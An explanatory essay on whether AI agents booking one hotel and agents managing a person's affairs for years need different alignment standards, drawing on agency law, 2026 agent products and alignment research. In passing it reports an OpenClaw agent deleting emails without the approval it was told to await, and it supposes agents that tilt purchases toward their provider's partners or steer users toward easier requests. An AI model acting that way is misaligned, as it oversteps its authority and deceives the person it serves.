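# Task delegates and standing representatives as targets for AI alignment

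## What separates a task delegate from a standing representative?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people want. A growing part of it concerns AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model that can operate other software, for example to open a browser, read an inbox or pay for something. *Designing Loyalty*, an issue brief from Stanford University (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), distinguishes agents from chatbots, which return text and wait for the next prompt. An agent takes a goal and chooses the steps towards it with little human involvement.

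An agent can act for someone in a single matter or in most of their affairs. Suppose Ana asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night. The agent searches, picks a hotel, books it and reports back, and its work is done. Now suppose Ana instead appoints an agent to handle her correspondence, money and medical appointments for ten years. Nobody can write down in advance everything that will involve. The agent will have to answer letters about events that hadn't happened when Ana appointed it, and on some days something will need doing even though she has asked for nothing.

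Much of the vocabulary for both cases comes from the law of agency, the body of law about people who act for others. Ana is the principal, the person for whom an agent acts. The acts she has authorised make up the agent's scope of authority. In the hotel case, one sentence comes close to stating that scope in full. In the ten-year case, the scope is wide and its limits are vague. For example, it may be unclear whether handling her money includes lending some of it to her brother. An AI agent also has a provider, the company that builds or runs it and can change its behaviour. A human secretary may have a staffing agency behind them, but the agency can't change the secretary's habits overnight, as a provider can change an AI agent's behaviour with a software update.

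The hotel agent is a task delegate because it takes on one bounded piece of work and its authority ends with it. The ten-year agent is a standing representative because it acts for Ana on many matters over a long period, partly on its own initiative.

### Length of appointment and use of judgement

The word "delegate" is confusing here because it has two senses. In an office, to delegate is to hand somebody a piece of work. In political theory, a representative under the delegate model should do what the represented would choose, while one under the trustee model should use its own judgement about what is best. The office sense concerns the size of the job, and the political sense concerns whose judgement settles a question. These vary independently, and human occupations include all four combinations.

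| | Follows the principal's instructions | Uses their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **One bounded piece of work** | A courier | A surgeon in one operation |
| **Many matters over a long period** | A personal secretary | The holder of a lasting power of attorney |

A courier delivers a parcel to an address and isn't supposed to judge whether the recipient deserves it. A surgeon also has one job, which the patient has agreed to beforehand, but the surgeon must decide how to handle an unexpected bleed while the patient is under anaesthetic. A personal secretary may manage someone's diary and letters for thirty years while the employer makes nearly every important decision. A lasting power of attorney is a legal document that lets a person in England or Wales name someone to make decisions about their money or health, which may include having to sell their house, even after they lose the ability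 to decide for themselves.

A longer appointment doesn't necessarily involve more discretion. A surgeon can need more of it in a four-hour operation than a secretary does in a whole career. So anyone who thinks a standing representative should answer to a different standard from a task delegate has to explain why the length or breadth of the role matters.

Ana's hotel agent is similar to the courier but not identical, since forty hotels may meet her limit and the agent has to pick one. Her ten-year agent could be like a secretary or more like an attorney, because the instruction "Handle my money" fits both.

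The table also simplifies in two ways. First, it treats length and breadth as going together, which they usually but not always do. A standing order at a bank may run for twenty years and do one thing, whereas a friend who looks after a house for a weekend may have to deal with anything that comes up. A standing representative, as the term applies here, has both length and breadth. Second, the table groups judgement with initiative, which concerns only who starts. A secretary who sees that two appointments clash will raise it unasked, then do whatever the employer decides. A surgeon needs the patient's consent to start an operation, but uses their own judgement in carrying it out. The distinction matters for the products now on sale, many of which have considerable initiative but little authority to finish what they start.

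### What an alignment target is

An alignment target is the standard for judging whether an agent's conduct is aligned. It is separate from the methods a provider uses to try to make the agent meet that standard, such as training, monitoring and permission settings.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists possible targets for AI alignment. An agent might follow a person's instructions or the intentions behind them. It might follow the person's preferences, either those revealed by their behaviour or those they would have if they were rational and well informed. It might serve their interests, meaning what is objectively good for them. Or it might act on values, doing what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

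In the hotel case, these candidates differ little. Read as a bare instruction, Ana's request allows any hotel in Lisbon at 149 euros, including one with no hot water, which her intention rules out. Her past bookings may show that she likes small, quiet places, and she would turn down a room next to a building site if she knew about the site. Her interests add little beyond a safe building. Her values matter only in unusual cases, for instance if the agent could lower the price by lying to the hotel about her age. An agent aiming at almost any of these standards would find the same few rooms, and when unsure, it can show her two and ask.

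Over ten years, a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests diverge more often. Suppose Ana's brother writes to ask for a loan of 2,000 euros while she is in hospital and cannot be reached. Her instructions don't cover the request. She may have been thinking of bills when she told the agent to handle her money, so her intention gives no clear answer either. She has lent to him twice before, which suggests she would want to do so again, but she may not know that he still owes money to a friend. Refusing the loan would protect her savings but might harm her family life.

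The target may be the same for both, with the standing representative merely meeting more hard cases because it serves longer and handles more. Or the two appointments may call for different targets, perhaps instructions and intentions for the hotel task and something closer to interests or informed preferences for the decade-long appointment. The difference might also lie outside Gabriel's list, which covers what an agent should go by but not when it should check with the principal or when it should stop.

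### The personal agents of 2026

Until recently this question was hypothetical, since the agents that companies sold to the public were task delegates. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described an agent that a user switched on from a menu inside a conversation and gave one job, such as buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. It worked on a virtual computer that preserved the context for that job. OpenAI trained it to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers, and the user had to supervise while it sent an email. Users could set a finished task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday, but that is much more limited than running someone's correspondence.

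Since then, several companies have begun to offer something closer to a standing representative. Google announced Gemini Spark, a "24/7 personal AI agent", on 19 May 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Google comes for OpenClaw with Gemini Spark* (2026). Meta launched Muse on 8 September, at first only for adults in the United States. Three weeks later, OpenAI launched dots for business customers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan. *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". By 2 December, dots had reached the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, along with users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

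People also use two open-source programs, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. OpenClaw, by the programmer Peter Steinberger, dates from November 2025, and the company Nous Research builds Hermes Agent. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, Mithun MK reported in October 2026 that users install the programs on their own hardware or a cheap rented server, connect them to messages, calendar, email and files, and then largely leave them alone. One user, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, has OpenClaw summarise his email and vacuum particular rooms of his home, and is adding a module to track the expiry dates of his groceries.

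The companies describe their products in terms that fit Ana's ten-year agent better than her hotel agent. OpenAI says dots take on "ongoing responsibilities" and calls them "an extension of you", a phrase highlighted at the launch in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026). *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promises everyone an agent that works around the clock on their relationships, health, career and finances. Muse can already reach some of this. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. All of this is launch material, so it is better evidence of what the companies want to sell than of how people use the products.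 No product in the group is much more than a year old, so nobody has yet had an agent for ten years.

What persists between sessions differs from product to product. A dot starts with ChatGPT's memory, its store of information about a user from earlier conversations, and then learns how the user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that users can start a conversation with a dot in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack or Microsoft Teams without losing the context. Muse, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the person, and the agent and the user's data sit together on a dedicated virtual machine. For Spark, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists sign-in cookies from the agent's remote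 browser and files from its remote computer, both of which Google saves for future sessions. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent rely on a text file, often named "soul", which MK describes as setting out the agent's identity, its values and what it must not do without asking.

Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent with data from many parts of a person's life can use information it gathered for unrelated tasks to infer things the person never disclosed, such as financial distress and cognitive decline. Persistent access makes such inferences possible, while an agent that only booked one hotel would rarely have enough information to make them.

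Dots go furthest in what they do unprompted. When the user is not working with it, a dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a post on a software company's blog, Reynar (2026) highlights an example from OpenAI's launch text in which a dot noticed that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. OpenAI's other examples include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a television the user had bought a few weeks earlier now cost 300 dollars less. There is only a little independent testimony. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a technology reporter and by her own account one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, describes setting up a dot on her phone and giving it no further input. It began sending her observations that,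 she writes, "honestly amazed" her.

Muse needs a goal from the user before it starts a project, but it then "advances the work on its own", as Meta puts it (quoted by Ortutay), and it can fill out forms and negotiate. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) says that it also volunteers ideas. Spark depends more on arrangements the user has made beforehand. Google distinguishes a task, such as planning and managing a business trip to London, from a schedule, which runs a task at a set time or when something happens. A user might tell Spark to propose a new itinerary whenever a flight is late. Spark then acts without a new request, but in response to a trigger the user chose.

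Google, OpenAI and Meta say similar things about approval. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) says that users choose which apps to connect and that Spark should ask before high-stakes actions. According to Google's help page, these include sending communications, modifying the user's data, buying things and submitting web forms. OpenAI's dots wait for approval before placing an order and always leave password changes to the user. Users can also write Custom Rules that require approval for an action or block it, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Meta's Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it, while a second agent, Sentinel, watches for anything the user has not approved, according to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026).

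These checks can fail. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues, who recount the incident, add that OpenClaw's makers designed it without safety guardrails, so the case is weaker evidence about the commercial products. Yet Google advises Spark's users not to schedule tasks they find sensitive, since a schedule may run while they are offline and unable to stop a mistake. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he trusts none of the commercial agents with his email, banking or health records because they could "decide to go beyond the scope of what they are told to do".

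With the approval settings on, these products resemble the personal secretary more than the attorney. They stay around and raise matters unasked, but the user decides. How much an agent does without the user is a design choice, as Genasci Smith and colleagues stress, and the developer, the company deploying it or the user may make that choice. A user who loosens the rules on a dot makes it somewhat more like the attorney without changing products, and may do so gradually, as individual approval requests become irritating.

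### Four points of comparison

Whether the two appointments set different alignment targets depends on how they compare on obligations, deference, refusal and termination.

Obligations are what the agent owes Ana beyond getting the job done. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty "within the scope of the delegated task". This is the duty not to put one's own or a third party's interests before the principal's. The scope is clear for the Lisbon hotel, but when an agent has ongoing responsibilities, it is harder to say what the task is and therefore how far loyalty extends. If the agent comes across an unclaimed refund in Ana's inbox, must it tell her, and does the answer change if she only asked for a hotel?

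Deference means doing what the principal says when the agent disagrees. Ana may insist on a hotel with dreadful reviews. She may also tell an agent that has worked for her for ten years to cancel a cardiology appointment she has already put off twice, and that agent will have the letters explaining why the doctor wanted to see her.

Refusal means that the agent declines to act at all, whether because the request would harm someone else, would harm Ana, or falls outside the agent's authority. If an agent refuses to book a room, Ana still has to book it. When an agent has handled her bank account for six years, the consequences of a refusal depend on what else has come to rely on that agent.

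Termination covers who can end the appointment, when it lapses automatically, and what the agent must do before leaving. The hotel agent's job seems to end with the booking, although the hotel might cancel the reservation a week later. The ten-year agent has passwords, half-answered letters and a prescription due on Thursday to hand over.

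## Is standing representation more than a long series of tasks?

Much of what Ana's ten-year agent does on an ordinary day looks like hotel booking. It pays an invoice, moves a dental appointment and answers a letter from the landlord. This suggests a short argument that the two appointments don't need different alignment targets:

1. Every act of a representative is a task.
2. An agent that is aligned on each task is aligned on the whole series.
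3. So the target that suits a task delegate also suits a standing representative.

The argument has practical appeal because, if it is sound, a provider can assess a standing representative by testing it on tasks such as invoices and hotel bookings. Those tests take an afternoon, whereas nobody can test an agent on ten years of someone's life.

The first premise is mostly harmless if "task" covers anything an agent does. The second moves from the parts to the whole, and such steps often fail. Ana might enjoy any one of five dinner invitations in a week but be miserable after accepting all five. So the premise is false if each task has its own narrow standard, as the hotel booking does. A defender could fairly reply that the agent handled the fifth invitation badly because it should have considered the other four. But this changes what "aligned on each task" means. The standard for each task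 now includes its effects on everything else in Ana's life, which makes the premise true but means that even a single dinner invitation calls for the representative's standard.

### What changes over a long appointment

Ana chose the hotel task herself, but over ten years the agent decides which letters matter and which subscriptions to question. It could do every task it chooses perfectly and still serve her badly by never comparing insurance policies. Choosing could itself be described as a task, such as finding what needs doing every Monday, but success is harder to judge. Anyone can check whether a hotel room is in Lisbon and costs less than 150 euros, while judging whether the agent found what needed doing requires knowing Ana's situation as a whole. Omissions are also hard to review, because if the agent never looks at a policy, Ana has no draft to reject.

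Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a related problem formally. Suppose an agent's reward function R(s, c) scores the state of the world, s, according to the context, c, such as the instruction now in force. Within each context the scores are exactly right. An agent that works across contexts then maximises the sum

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

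Such an agent gains by entering contexts where it scores highly and staying in them. It might persuade Ana to make easier requests, then satisfy each one perfectly. To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an agent that ranks outcomes only when the sequence of contexts is the same. Because it wouldn't rank outcomes across different sequences, it would have no reliable tendency to push Ana towards one request or another. The researchers concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and that many deployed systems only roughly resemble the ideal maximisers in the theory. This design would suit a hotel agent well, but it is an awkward fit for a representative, whose job includes getting Ana to deal with things she hadn't thought of.

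A long appointment also gives the agent more access to Ana's life and more knowledge of her. By year eight it has her passwords, her medical letters and a good idea of what she agrees to when she is tired. A defender of the second premise can reply that a better-informed agent simply does each task better, and that Ana can lend access for one task and withdraw it afterwards. The reply is largely right about access. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Limited AGI* (2017) that a system whose activities are limited in scope may need only limited powers, although he adds that good limits are harder to design than they look, because particular abilities often follow from more general ones.

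Knowledge is harder to lend for one task and then withdraw, since much of its value comes from using it in other tasks. An agent that has read the cardiologist's letter can warn Ana against a hotel at the top of Lisbon's steepest hill. It could also mention the letter to her employer while arranging her sick leave. A standard for single tasks doesn't settle which of these uses is acceptable, because it doesn't cover carrying knowledge from one task to another.

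Ana will probably read the first ten letters before they go out, then skim every fifth, and after a year read none. By year six she may not know which company supplies her electricity. Trusting a good record is sensible as long as the letters she no longer reads resemble the ones she did read. But how much she checks also affects what the agent has to do. While she reads everything, an agent that answers her questions honestly tells her enough. Once she stops, it also needs to volunteer what she would otherwise have seen and keep her papers in a state that lets her take over. These duties don't belong to any particular letter. Long reliance may also change what Ana wants, which is a separate problem.

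### A 2% tilt

The most measurable objection to the second premise is that small errors in the same direction add up. Suppose Ana's agent spends 40,000 euros a year for her, in 800 purchases that average 50 euros. It slightly favours products from its provider's commercial partners, so 2% of her spending buys her nothing. This bias costs her one euro on an average purchase and 2.80 euros on a 140-euro hotel room, but 800 euros over a year and 8,000 over ten. The bias need not be intentional. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, which would rule out a deliberate bias but not one the company had failed to notice.

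Another agent might make errors of the same size but with no common direction. On each purchase it is equally likely to do one euro better or one euro worse than Ana would have done, independently of the other purchases. Over 8,000 purchases the expected total is zero. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically falls from zero, is one euro times the square root of 8,000, or about 89 euros. The total loss from errors in a common direction grows in proportion to the number of purchases, while the typical total of independent errors grows only with the square root of that number.

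Independent errors don't always cancel. An extra cardiology appointment doesn't make up for a missed one. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one act out of a thousand, Ana should expect about eight such mistakes in 8,000 acts, and at least one is almost certain. But she will probably hear about a serious mistake from the clinic or the bank, and can then address the cause.

Ana gets no such warning of the tilt. Suppose the prices of comparable goods typically vary by 10 euros around a fair price. A surcharge of one euro then can't be detected from any single receipt. To distinguish it from chance with reasonable confidence, someone would have to compare about 400 purchases, or six months of Ana's shopping, with their fair prices. The uncertainty in the average would then be 50 cents, half the size of the tilt.

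Defenders of the reductive argument have a good reply. An agent with a 2% tilt isn't aligned on each task, since it is one euro out on an average purchase, and the total is 2% out because the purchases are. If every purchase were perfect, the total would be too. The premise therefore holds for a perfect agent, but real agents need some tolerance, and people set it by what is worth arguing about. It makes sense for Ana to spend a day recovering 8,000 euros, but not an hour recovering one. So an agent can stay within her tolerance on every purchase and exceed it over the decade. Whether the errors add up to 89 euros or 8,000 depends on whether they share a direction, which can't be determined from a single purchase.

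Ana would still lose 8,000 euros if she used a new task delegate for each of the 8,000 purchases and all of them ran on the same biased model, because the loss comes from repeating the same bias. The example therefore shows less about standing representatives than it seems to. With a long appointment, though, Ana also stops reading receipts and stops deciding each time who should do the shopping.

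### Genies, sovereigns and intent

Alignment theorists drew similar lines long before anyone could buy a personal agent, though usually with far more powerful systems in mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, from a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue "broad and possibly very long-range objectives". That description mentions breadth and duration, but the distinction mainly concerns discretion, because the genie differs in waiting for commands. A genie could serve Ana in all her affairs for ten years if she gave every command, and it would then be much like the personal secretary.

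Bostrom sees only a slight difference between the two types, and thinks each could more or less imitate the other. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, suggests comparing them by how far they pursue goals and how much say people keep in what they do. Grace notes that by that measure, an AI that works in an office and never takes over the world is also a sovereign.

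Either type of agent might describe its plan before acting on it, as Meta's Muse does. Grace argues that the description has to leave most things out, and that an agent that doesn't know how it is wrong about a person's values can't pick out the details that would alarm them. A preview of a year of Ana's finances would have to omit far more than a preview of one hotel booking, which can be nearly complete.

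Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, puts more weight on a goal's breadth than on its duration. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. A task-based AGI pursues short-term goals that its users identify, and it can finish each one with a limited amount of space, time and effort. Yudkowsky's example is a system that can paint all cars pink without also filling the reachable universe with pink cars. Booking a hotel is such a task, because more effort adds little once Ana has a suitable room. "Look after my money" isn't, because the agent could always look for a higher return. An agent that only pays bills for ten years would still count as task-based, since it can finish each payment.

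Duration is more prominent in a contrast drawn by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015) describes an ambitious system that learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes and could go on pursuing them after the person's death. A narrow system learns what the person is trying to do now, such as schedule an appointment. Duration here means how far ahead the goals lie, not how long the agent serves, so a narrow agent could keep Ana's diary for thirty years. The contrast also involves discretion, because the ambitious system may spend months on subgoals that the person would never have chosen.

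Christiano's better-known idea, intent alignment, applies to both of Ana's agents. An agent is intent-aligned with her if it is trying to do what she wants it to do. If it books a quiet hotel because it wrongly believes she likes quiet, it is still aligned. The definition sets no limit on duration, breadth or discretion, so it is the best support for the view that one target covers both appointments. Its weak point over ten years is the phrase "what she wants", because Ana may not yet have a wish on a matter such as her brother's loan.

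Researchers also disagree about whether to align powerful AI with instructions or with values, which is partly a question of how much discretion it should have. A system that follows instructions leaves decisions with people, who can tell it to explain itself or to stop. Whether it would stop is a separate question, which researchers have modelled as the "off-switch game". But instructions can be foolish or harmful, and they don't cover situations that their author didn't foresee. A system with good values could still act well in those cases, but it might be harder to correct if its developers had got the values slightly wrong. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that, at the very least, there must be limits on what users can get an AI system to do to other people.

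The companies combine the two. In March 2026 OpenAI described a "chain of command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply, as the core of its rules for model behaviour. Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models in January. It includes firm prohibitions, but its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need broad principles if they are to show good judgement "across a wide range of novel situations". On this argument, an agent that faces a wider range of situations needs more discretion. If it is right, Ana's hotel agent could manage with instructions, but her ten-year agent would eventually need discretion too.

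### When imperfect alignment is good enough

Ana could also ask the more practical question of whether she is better off with the agent than without it. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the answer depends on how far the agent's values differ from hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. People already make such trade-offs when they pay a financial adviser because the advice is worth more to them than the fees.

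The most demanding case is universal delegation, in which Ana would hand over any decision. For every possible decision, she must expect the agent's choice to be at least as good, by her own standards, as any option she could pick herself. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this requires near-perfect agreement. If Ana would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer the same act. The proof assumes, among other things, that any two acts can be combined into a third that follows one in some circumstances and the other in the rest. Such combinations make it possible to turn any single disagreement into a decision in which nothing else is at stake, and Ana would do better to make that decision herself.

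Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In their example, the only decisions are bets on rain. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent's forecast is either 60% or 40%, and she is sure that it will rain if the forecast is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. Because the agent is underconfident, it will reject some bets that she would accept if she knew its forecast. She should still let it decide every rain bet, because she never expects to do better on her own.

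People usually appoint an agent before they know which decisions will come up. To model this, Herrmann and colleagues reduce each decision to accepting or rejecting a gamble. The loss, L, is the expected size of the mistakes, which include winning gambles rejected as well as losing gambles accepted. The gain, G, is the expected payoff from the winning gambles accepted. The score is S = L − G, so a lower score is better, and the principal should delegate when

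S(delegate) ≤ S(self).

The left side is the score for the agent's choices on the problems the agent would face. The right side is the score for the principal's choices on the problems she would face without the agent. The problems can differ because an agent with greater reach gets into different situations. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob has access to the same three plus two more that never lose money. Alice's score is −0.11 and Bob's is −1.57, so she should delegate to him even though he is no wiser.

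In the hotel case, Ana and the agent could choose from nearly the same rooms in Lisbon, so reach hardly matters. Ana gains from delegating if the agent's greater accuracy outweighs its misalignment. If the agent searches forty hotels where Ana would have looked at five, and so finds a room worth 15 euros a night more to her, she can accept misalignment that costs her 2.80 euros.

Over ten years, all three quantities matter. Suppose, for the shopping alone, that the agent's wider search saves Ana 5% of the 40,000 euros she spends each year, but the tilt loses her 2%. She is 1,200 euros a year better off with the agent. On these figures she should appoint it, even though an honest agent would save her another 8,000 euros over the decade.

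The agent's reach could reverse this, because it can reply to a fraudulent email at three in the morning or enter an automated negotiation that Ana would never have entered. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even perfect alignment might not justify delegation if the agent's powers lead to worse problems. The ten-year appointment is also much closer than the hotel booking to handing over whatever decisions might arise, which is the case that demands near-perfect agreement. Ana can move away from that extreme by keeping some decisions for herself, such as whether to sell her home.

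This model doesn't settle the dispute about targets. It measures both appointments by Ana's own values, which favours the view that they differ only in how closely the agent must match her. But whether an appointment benefits the person who makes it is a separate question from whether the agent behaves as it should. For example, an accountant who saves a client 2,000 euros a year and steals 800 leaves the client better off but still acts wrongly.

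The model also leaves out most of what happens over time. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties are ideal reasoners, and they leave sequences of decisions to later work. As a start, they treat repeated delegation as a learning problem, in which the principal tries both delegating and not delegating and gradually favours whichever gives better results. Their preliminary simulations converge on the right policy, but they warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Ana can learn from forty hotel bookings but not from selling her only house. To learn this way, she also has to be able to see the results and go back to doing the work herself, and long reliance makes both harder.

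### Standards for a role

Herrmann and colleagues take Ana's preferences as given. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong place to start, because preferences derive from values and are often incomplete. Someone may have no settled view about how to weigh a career against time with their children. Such gaps seldom matter in a bounded job like planning a trip or buying groceries, where people know roughly how to weigh cost against quality and an agent can learn a single scale for ranking the options. But a scale learned for groceries is little help in choosing medical treatment, and Ana's preferences will change over ten years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that combining solutions to many narrow problems won't produce an assistant for a whole life, which amounts to rejecting the second premise of the reductive argument.

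They propose instead that an agent should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which are the criteria for doing its task well if it is a narrow system and the ideal of a good assistant if it is a general-purpose one. A good assistant doesn't assume that Ana's preferences in one context hold in another. If she has to choose between a treatment that may prolong her life and one that will leave her more comfortable, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It respects her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might talk her out of acting in anger or refuse to help her harm someone.

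Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do some of this under another name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between a model's answers, and developers train the model on those choices. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would like it themselves, so the model learns something closer to a standard than to anyone's preferences. Researchers rarely describe it that way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

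The proposal leaves open who writes the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively, which means that other people's idea of a good assistant would partly govern how Ana's agent treats her. If her values can outrank her requests, someone also has to decide when, and an agent that misjudges this could wrongly override her requests for the sake of her values.

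Taken literally, the proposal implies many targets. A travel agent and a bookkeeper answer to different norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend a plurality of norms for a plurality of AI systems. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a brief from the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of nurses and physicians. Nurses' training may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. An AI system built on the pooled preferences of both groups could miss those differences. Yet both professions accept the same broad principles, including respect for patients' autonomy and the duty to avoid harm. The number of targets therefore depends on whether one counts "meet the standards of your role" as a single target or counts each role's standards separately, which would produce dozens.

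Ana's ten-year agent is part bookkeeper, part secretary and part medical go-between, so it might answer to several sets of norms at once or to the single ideal of a good assistant. Neither way of counting gives exactly two sets of norms, one for task delegates and one for standing representatives. The distinction is worth drawing only if some norms apply because an appointment continues, whatever the trade. Plausible candidates include a duty to make sure Ana can still check the work and a duty to account for a whole year's purchases as well as each one. Both duties could apply to a bookkeeper or a nurse in a ten-year post, but wouldn't apply to a courier delivering a single parcel.

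## What does the law require of someone hired for one errand and of someone appointed for years?

Courts have long had to decide what people owe when they are hired to run an errand or to manage someone's affairs. Their decisions are a good place to look for norms that apply only because an appointment continues. Suppose for now that both of Ana's agents are people, a travel agent for the hotel and an assistant for the ten-year appointment.

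In the United States, most agency law comes from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, condenses those decisions into books called Restatements. The third Restatement of agency law dates from 2006, and Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls it the most authoritative text on the subject. DeMott, its lead drafter, notes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the rules differ little from one state to another.

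### How an agency begins

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency in section 1.01. An agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. They don't need a written contract, and the agent can be a volunteer.

Open Casebook's teaching text *Agency Law* (2025) uses a bicycle shop to show that agency requires the owner's consent and control. A stranger who sees the owner's job advertisement and starts serving customers without speaking to her isn't her agent, because she never agreed to take the stranger on. Someone who repairs the shop's bicycles in an alley, at hours he chooses and without following the shop's manual, isn't her agent either, because she doesn't control the work.

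Someone who requests a very short job may have no control over how it is done. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) discusses *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, a case close to Ana's hotel booking. Customers of Priceline's "Name Your Own Price" service chose their dates, an area, a star rating and a price. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference on top of its fee. Some customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their travel agent and had no right to keep that money without telling them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because customers, after bidding, had no further say in how Priceline got the room or what it paid. They had set limits in advance, but control in agency law means being able to give further instructions along the way, and the booking was too fast for that.

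Whether Ana's errand creates an agency therefore depends on how the other person carries it out. If a travel agent spends an afternoon ringing hotels, she can call him while he is still looking and lower her limit to 120 euros. An intermediary who immediately matches her bid to his own stock of rooms may owe her no more than a shopkeeper would. A ten-year appointment always leaves her time to intervene.

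### Actual and apparent authority

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to do it. Actual authority also covers steps that the principal never mentioned but that the job needs, which lawyers call implied authority. For example, Ana's travel agent may give the hotel her name and arrival time even if she mentioned neither.

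*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares implied authority to the problem of incomplete goals in AI, since in both cases nobody can list every acceptable act beforehand. In the paper's example, a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service with recent problems. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded his authority and would have to pay the extra $50.

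Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes, and under section 2.03 that belief must be traceable to the principal. Suppose Ana tells a hotel by email that the travel agent is booking for her but doesn't mention her limit, and the agent agrees to pay 180 euros a night. He has no actual authority to pay that much, but the hotel could probably hold Ana to the price. She could then recover her loss from him.

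Years of service don't necessarily widen an agent's authority. Open Casebook includes a Nebraska case about Frank Koricic, who lived with his elderly mother and had signed medical papers for her since 1998, after discussing them with her. When she entered a nursing home in 2005, he signed the admission papers, including an optional arbitration agreement, in an office while she was in her room. The state's Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign what the home required for admission, but not to give up his mother's right to go to court. In a Pennsylvania case, a wife had authority to sign a similar agreement because her blind husband had told the nurse that she should sign for him and was there while she did. The courts looked at what each principal had said about the papers in question.

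A principal's silence can widen an agent's authority, however, which matters more in a long appointment. DeMott explains that if a principal doesn't object when an agent oversteps, the agent may reasonably take that as permission to do the same again. If Ana notices that her assistant has started renewing magazine subscriptions without asking, and she says nothing for three years, he probably now has authority to renew them. But ratification, which means approving an act afterwards, requires the principal to know the material facts. An assistant who knows that Ana no longer reads her statements would find it hard to argue that her silence meant approval.

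### Special and general agents

The second Restatement, published in 1958, distinguished between a special agent, who is close to the task delegate, and a general agent, who is close to the standing representative. Under section 3, quoted in DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*, a general agent conducts "a series of transactions involving a continuity of service". A special agent conducts a single transaction, or several without that continuity. Ana's travel agent is a special agent, and her assistant is a general agent. If she hired a new person for each of 8,000 purchases, each would be a special agent.

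The distinction mattered mainly when an agent disobeyed and a third party wanted to be paid. A principal could be liable for a general agent's unauthorised deal even if she had privately forbidden it. One case discussed in 1928, during the drafting of the first Restatement, involved a grocer who appoints a manager but tells him not to buy sugar. The manager buys it anyway, from a supplier who has never heard of the business. Floyd Mechem, who led the drafting, thought the grocer wasn't liable. His adviser Warren Seavey disagreed, and took over the draft when Mechem died later that year. The first two Restatements made the principal liable in such cases, and the second attributed the liability to an "inherent agency power" that came from the relationship itself.

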